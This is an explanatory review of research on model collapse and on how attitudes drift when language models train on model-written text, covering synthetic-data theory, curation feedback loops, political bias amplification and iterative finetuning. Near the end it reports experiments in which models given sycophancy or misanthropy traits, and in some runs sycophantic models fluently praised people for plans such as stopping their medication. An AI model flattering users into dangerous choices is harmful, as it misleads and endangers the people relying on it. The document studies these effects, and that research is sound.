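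| Synthetic share | Error with 10,000 examples | Error with 1,000,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| 10% | 0.0200 | 0.0101 |

With only real data, using a hundred times as many examples makes the error a hundred times smaller. If 10% of the data is synthetic, the same increase only halves the error. At 1%, synthetic data barely affects the error with 10,000 examples but doubles it with a million. This is what Dohmatob and colleagues mean when they say that even 1% can cause collapse. Giving synthetic examples less weight reduces the error that remains however much data is added, but eliminating it requires reducing their weight to zero.

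The argument depends on c² staying above zero however much data there is, so all the synthetic text has to be wrong in the same direction. Independent mistakes would cancel out. The paper also counts any data that departs from the test data as synthetic, whoever produced it. By that standard, human-written spam and gardening myths also keep a model's error above some minimum, and models have improved enormously despite them. AI-written text is a special problem only if it is further from the truth than the human text it displaces, or if its errors are more consistent.

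The paper's language-model tests are less conclusive than its theory. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on children's stories, had it write more, and trained new models on mixtures of the original and generated stories. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment didn't reach that point. Here too, a language model had written the original stories.

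The two results are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that error needn't keep growing from one generation to the next, and Dohmatob and colleagues show that it may stop falling as data grows. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' formula shows both effects. After 100 rounds of accumulation, there are 100 times as many examples, but the error is 1.63 times its initial value. With that many real examples, the error would have fallen to about a hundredth of its initial value. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise notes that accumulation leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

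Later theory suggests that the order of training matters. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) studied synthetic examples that pair real inputs with answers from a biased model. Shuffling these with real examples produced the same kind of floor. Training on the synthetic examples first and then on the real ones removed the floor, because the later stage could correct what the model had learned from the synthetic answers.

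A developer can't easily do this with AI-written pages from a crawl, which are unlabelled and mixed with other text. Saving text from before 2022 for the end of training would be a rough substitute. Olmo 3's developers did something closer to the reverse by concentrating their synthetic data late in pretraining. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the theory assumes that real answers are better, and a model's worked solution to a math problem may well be better than the average web page.

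### Larger experiments

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. They compared unfiltered text from Common Crawl with three kinds of synthetic text, all from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model:

- web pages rewritten in clear, Wikipedia-like prose;
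- web pages rewritten as questions and answers;
- new textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages.

With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training on only rewritten text was no faster. The best share of rewritten text was usually around 30%.

Textbooks written by a model did worse than rewritten web pages. Models trained entirely or two-thirds on these textbooks had clearly higher loss than models trained on web text alone. With one-third textbooks, loss fell below that of the web-text models after about 20 billion tokens. Kang and colleagues see the poor textbook results as consistent with model collapse. A likely reason is that the textbooks contain only what the model had already learned, without the human author's knowledge that a rewritten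 page keeps.

They also estimated the loss that each kind of data would approach with unlimited data and model size. This limit was lower for every mixture of web and synthetic text than for web text alone, which is strong evidence that synthetic text doesn't have to do harm. It doesn't refute the theorem, because unfiltered web text is full of junk and a rewrite can remove some of it. The estimates also extrapolate well beyond the models actually trained.

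Rewrites from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model worked better as training data than those from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter version brought no further gain, and its Wikipedia-like rewrites worked slightly worse. As chatbots improve, their text may therefore not keep getting better to train on.

*It's All Training* (2026) goes further and uses no web crawl. Its developers turned about 58,000 Wikipedia articles into 80 billion tokens of synthetic questions, answers, reasoning and exercises. A 600-million-parameter model trained on this text scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests than two models of the same size and computing budget, one trained on Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. Those two had needed extra training to answer in the right format, and they still scored no better than chance on a test of academic knowledge. The model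 trained on synthetic text did poorly compared with another company's similar-sized model on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

When the developers used rotating instructions to ask one large model for questions, its phrasings fell within a narrow range. To get a wider range, they had to vary each request by difficulty, style, language and kind of user. A business owner who asks a chatbot for a web page has no reason to vary the request this way.

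All of these larger experiments cover a single generation. They show that developers can make good use of synthetic text, especially when they base it on human writing. They don't show what happens over several generations, when each new model learns from pages written by the one before. Average loss and multiple-choice scores would also reveal little about whether a model had forgotten a rare subject such as medlars.

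### Which setting does the web resemble?

The web is much closer to accumulation than to replacement. In one respect it is better than Gerstgrasser and colleagues' version of accumulation, because people keep writing new text. Even among new English articles, AI wrote only about half. Older crawls also hold many human-written pages that have since disappeared from the web.

But developers train on a sample of the accumulated data, not all of it. Schaeffer and colleagues report that error seems to stabilize in that case too, though nobody had proved it. A developer who uses mostly recent crawls, or keeps only the latest version of each page, is partly replacing old data rather than accumulating it. The rate of growth also matters, because the reassuring formula assumes that every round adds the same amount of synthetic data. In one earlier image experiment, quality fell despite accumulation,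 apparently because each round added twice as much synthetic data as everything collected before it.

Many different models write the web's AI text, but each experiment above used a single line of models, each descended from the last. Dolezal and colleagues call it an open question whether degradation persists across many unrelated models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) offers a partial theoretical answer. It treats models as a network in which some learn from others, and finds that a model collapses if an unstable source feeds into it, directly or through other models. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the model that wrote the data had stable sources. By this account, the number of models matters less than whether each has a dependable supply of outside information, and several models that share a blind spot would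 still pass it on to models trained on their text.

People also decide what to publish. Hardly anyone would post the passage about jackrabbits on a page about churches, and a site owner who knows the subject may correct a chatbot's mistakes. This selection probably keeps out the worst errors, which the laboratory experiments left in. It could still reduce variety if owners all choose the draft that sounds most professional or seems most likely to rank well in search. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left the effect of human selection for future work.

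Developers' filters help keep average error low by removing gibberish, but if they also discard an eccentric human-written page about medlars, they speed up the loss of rare cases.

Schaeffer and colleagues reach a similarly mixed conclusion. They expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error. They do expect models to lose some rare content, though they can't say how much or how fast, and they think the gains from additional data may change. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments and so is not a neutral judge, but the later evidence from Kang and colleagues fits this forecast well. The loss of rare content is the part relevant to attitudes, because a model could keep predicting most text accurately while uncommon views of people disappeared from its writing.

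### Has a released model collapsed?

None of this research identifies a released model that got worse because it trained on AI-written web text. Newer models are far more capable than those from before ChatGPT, so there has been no general breakdown so far, but larger models, better data and longer post-training could easily be hiding smaller losses.

The small models trained on FineWeb's newest crawls showed no decline on benchmarks either. But Myakala and colleagues cite work in which models kept writing fluent, confident prose after their factual accuracy began to fall, so a casual user might not notice a decline.

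Uniform chatbot prose isn't good evidence of collapse, because post-training can make a model's answers more alike even if people wrote all of its pretraining text. To isolate the effect of AI-written pages, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with those pages and one with human-written pages on the same subjects from the same years. The developer would then have to test both models on obscure facts and unusual styles as well as standard benchmarks, and repeat the experiment over several generations of models. At the scale of a leading model this would be very expensive, and no developer is known to have done it.

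## How attitudes change over repeated rounds of training on model text

The mix of attitudes can change over generations of models by chance or by selection. A rare attitude, like a rare subject, can be missing from a sample of text by chance. Selection happens when people or software keep choosing one kind of text over another, which pushes the mix in one direction.

### Losing an attitude by chance

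Suppose 1% of documents express a particular stance, such as concern for strangers. The chance that a random sample of n documents contains none of them is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 37% for 100 documents and practically zero for 10,000.

A stance can also dwindle over several rounds. One sample might contain it in 0.9% of documents, and the next model then starts from 0.9%. Averaged over many possible histories, the share stays at 1%, so chance favors neither kindness nor cruelty. In any single history, though, the share wanders until the stance disappears or, one time in a hundred, takes over completely. If p is the starting share and each model copies its sample exactly, a standard approximation from population genetics gives

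average number of rounds ≈ −2n × [p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)].

If a stance starts at 1%, chance alone takes an average of about 11 rounds to eliminate it or make it universal with 100 documents per round, 1,100 rounds with 10,000, and over 100 million rounds with a billion. Chance affects kind and cruel attitudes the same way if they are equally rare. At the scale of the web, it is far too slow to matter except for the very rarest attitudes.

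### Sampling that favors common text

Models usually write with sampling settings that make rare text rarer. Suppose a model gives "forgave" a 1% chance and "reported" a 99% chance in a story about a thief. A temperature setting of 0.8 raises each probability to the power 1.25 and rescales them, so "forgave" appears 0.32% of the time. If the next model learns that rate and uses the same setting, "forgave" falls to 0.08%. Another setting, nucleus sampling, keeps only the most likely words whose probabilities add up to a set total, such as 95%. It would remove "forgave" in the first round, however much text the model wrote.

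Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, used both settings. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on 50,000 passages, had each model write 50,000 more, and repeated this for ten generations. Each generation started from the same base model, so changes could pass between generations only through the text. They tracked 50 grammatical constructions. In the LLaMA-2 runs, the rarest quarter of these kept 32% of its original variety, measured by entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88%.

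Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, while plain syntactic ones lasted 8.7. These are features of grammar rather than attitudes, but people often express attitudes through them. The gardener might have reassured beginners by asking, "Who hasn't cut too much in their first year?"

Guo and colleagues compare repeated training on model text to the way human languages change as each generation learns from the last. Learners tend to make a language more regular, and so did the models, which replaced "wrung" with "wringed". English irregular verb forms declined by 42.7%. When the 30% of passages that did worst on tests of conveying information were discarded each round, the link between meaning and sentence structure was preserved and irregular forms fell by only 15.3%. Discarding a random 30% preserved that link no better than keeping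 every passage. A filter can therefore slow the losses, but one that scores how well a passage conveys information won't necessarily preserve a rare attitude.

### What people choose to keep

Selection happens at several points. Preference training makes an assistant more likely to give the kinds of answers raters liked, which affects everything it later writes for the web. A site owner may ask for several drafts and publish one. Developers' filters then keep only some of the published pages.

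Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when people choose among a model's outputs and the next model trains on their choices. Each output x has a reward r(x), which measures how much people like it. The chance that someone picks it from a group is e^r(x) divided by the sum of the same quantity over the whole group. If the groups are very large, then

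share of x after t rounds ∝ original share of x × e^(t × r(x)).

The average reward climbs toward the highest level the first model could produce, and the variation in reward shrinks to zero. Even if nobody intends it, the effect is the same as training the first model directly on people's preferences, with each round weakening the restraint on how far the model may move.

Even a mild preference has a large effect. Suppose people see two drafts at a time and pick a friendly one over a neutral one two times in three. If friendly drafts have share p, then

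next share = p² + 2p(1 − p) × 2/3.

A friendly stance that starts at 1% reaches 16% after 10 rounds and 84% after 20. If people reject a hostile stance as often as they choose the friendly one, it falls from 1% to about 0.02% in 10 rounds.

Human text limits these changes. The table shows the level at which the friendly share settles if, in every round, some of the training text comes from people and 1% of that human text is friendly.

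| Share of training text that is model-written | Friendly share in the long run |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 67% |
| 100% | 100% |

Above about 75% model-written text, the friendly share grows faster than human text can dilute it. If people chose among many drafts instead of two, the threshold would be about 50%. Ferbach and colleagues likewise prove that the reward still rises when real data stays in the mix, and that with enough real data the model stays close to where it started.

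The proofs assume that everyone shares one fixed taste, that all the drafts come from a single model, and that the next model copies the chosen drafts perfectly. The experiments used simple artificial data and small images, not text. In one, images were rewarded for how confidently a classifier could identify them, whatever they showed. The mix of objects still became lopsided because the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others, but the mix stayed roughly even when two-thirds of the training images were real. Site owners who pick the most professional draft could similarly change the web's attitudes without meaning to.

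Later work doesn't assume a single fixed taste. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets people's preferences change along with the model and warns that both could drift. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers people who choose maliciously, and finds in image tests that adding a limited amount of real data doesn't stop them.

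### Goodwill or flattery?

Selection favors whatever text people pick, which may not be text that shows goodwill. Ferbach and colleagues' formula implies that two kinds of text with the same reward keep their original ratio forever. If readers like honest encouragement and flattery equally, and the first model writes four times as much of one as the other, later models will too. Both might replace hostile text, but selection would not make the models more sincere.

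A slight preference for flattery would reverse that ratio. If people chose flattery over honest encouragement 55% of the time and had many drafts to choose from, the ratio of flattery to encouragement would grow by a factor of 1.22 each round. After ten rounds, flattery would be nearly twice as common as encouragement. Readers who find out a year later that the advice was bad can't change which draft was published.

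### Passing text along without retraining

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had models pass text along a chain without training on it. They gave six models 20 human-written texts each, with an instruction to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Each output became the next input for 50 steps, and they ran every combination five times.

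Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero. Positivity behaved differently. When the models rephrased the text, cheerful texts mostly stayed cheerful and gloomy ones gloomy, but the two freer instructions pulled texts toward a more positive tone. To estimate where a chain was heading, the researchers fitted a line,

final score = a + b × initial score.

A text that starts at a/(1 − b) is predicted to stay there, and 1 − b measures how strongly other texts move toward that value. This tendency was stronger for toxicity than for positivity, difficulty or length.

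In two model families, the base and post-trained versions ended at similar levels of toxicity and positivity, so post-training alone didn't cause the shift toward milder text. Text on the web could become milder in a similar way when site owners have chatbots rewrite pages that other chatbots wrote. But a politely worded scam could keep its purpose through all 50 steps.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found a similar decline in an earlier experiment that did retrain its models. Toxicity drifted downward over repeated rounds when GPT-2, an early language model, generated text by searching for the most probable continuation. The outputs were less toxic than the training data, and the difference accumulated over the rounds. With nucleus sampling, toxicity was much more stable.

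### Politics and stereotypes over generations

The effect on political attitudes depends heavily on the setup. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Each later model trained only on the previous model's versions of the articles, which were generated without randomness. A classifier labeled 46.8% of the original GPT-2's articles as right-leaning. That share rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation of training on model text. In one example, "illegal immigrants" consistently replaced the original article's "undocumented immigrant".

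The text also became less coherent, but the bias grew even in runs where countermeasures kept the quality up. So attitudes can shift without the kind of breakdown that users would notice.

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, came closer to the web's situation by adding new human text in every round and keeping the old text. In each of 20 generations, they fine-tuned one of four small base models on a sample from the growing pool. With tweets by US senators, neutral tweets gradually replaced those at both extremes. Strong average leanings shrank, a moderate left-wing leaning grew, and a moderate right-wing one reversed. If attitudes toward people changed the same way, neutral text would gradually replace expressions of both devotion and hatred.

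They also found that different kinds of text influenced each other very little. When they trained models on Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter text together, only 3 of the 21 significant effects on quality and variety crossed from one source to another. This is a reason to doubt that repeated rounds of training on cheerful sales copy would greatly change how models write in arguments or conversations.

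Stereotypes can grow before a model's academic test score falls. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly continued the pretraining of a small Qwen model on biographies it had written, and measured the gap in how well it recognized men's and women's professions. In one version, the gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round, while the model's score on the academic test MMLU barely changed, from 42.1% to 42.0%. By the fifth round, the gap was 19.4 and the MMLU score was 32.1%.

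Some of this may have little to do with model-written text, because training on the human biographies had already raised the gap from 10.3 to 13.2. In another version, the gap grew at first and then fell back to 13.5, but by then the model was doing no better than random guessing on MMLU, so the fall may only reflect a general loss of ability.

### Starting with a model that dislikes people

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of attitudes toward humanity. "Idempotent" means that repeating a step changes nothing further. The researchers gave each model one of seven traits, including misanthropy, sycophancy and a general tendency to give harmful advice. Each model then produced training examples for the next. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points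 in the fourth round or later as amplification.

When each round started again from the original model and trained on the previous model's chat answers, traits mostly faded or held steady. The same was true with free-form documents, where traits grew stronger in only 12 of 270 runs. The document runs tested harmful advice, mystical bliss and pessimism about Nvidia's stock, but not misanthropy.

Chance seems to explain many of the exceptions. Some traits grew when each round used 30 examples but not when it used 50. With larger samples of chat answers, one trait held steady for 20 rounds. The researchers also took selected cases in which a chat model's trait had grown and reran them from scratch with new random choices. The trait grew again in only 1 of 170 runs.

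Preference training, by contrast, reliably increased superstitious optimism and mystical bliss, sometimes to an extreme, while the answers often remained coherent. In each round, the researchers trained a model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's, then started the next round from the trained weights. The two attitudes mostly stopped growing when every round started from the original model instead.

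A new model trained on a web crawl is more like the versions that start again, because it usually begins with fresh weights and imitates the text in the crawl. If a company keeps updating one assistant on user feedback, that assistant is more like the version that amplified traits. Roe and colleagues single out sycophancy as a trait likely to grow in such an assistant, since users may consistently prefer agreeable answers. In the few chat runs where sycophancy grew, the models fluently praised people for plans such as stopping their medication.

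The experiments differ in what they carry from one round to the next:

| Experiment | What happens each round | Rounds | What the researchers tracked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perez and colleagues | Models pass text along, with no retraining | 50 | Toxicity and positivity |
| Guo and colleagues | Fine-tuning on model text | 10 | Grammar |
| Wang and colleagues | Fine-tuning on model text | 10 | Political leaning |
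| Kovač and colleagues | Fine-tuning on model and human text | 20 | Political leaning |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Continued pretraining on model text | 5 | Gender stereotypes |
| Roe and colleagues | Fine-tuning or preference training on model text | Up to 20 | Seven traits, including misanthropy |

No known experiment has measured attitudes toward humanity across generations of models pretrained from scratch. Roe and colleagues deliberately gave models a trait and then fine-tuned on small sets, often of only a few dozen examples. Their results can't show whether faint goodwill or dislike, spread thinly through trillions of tokens, would grow or fade.
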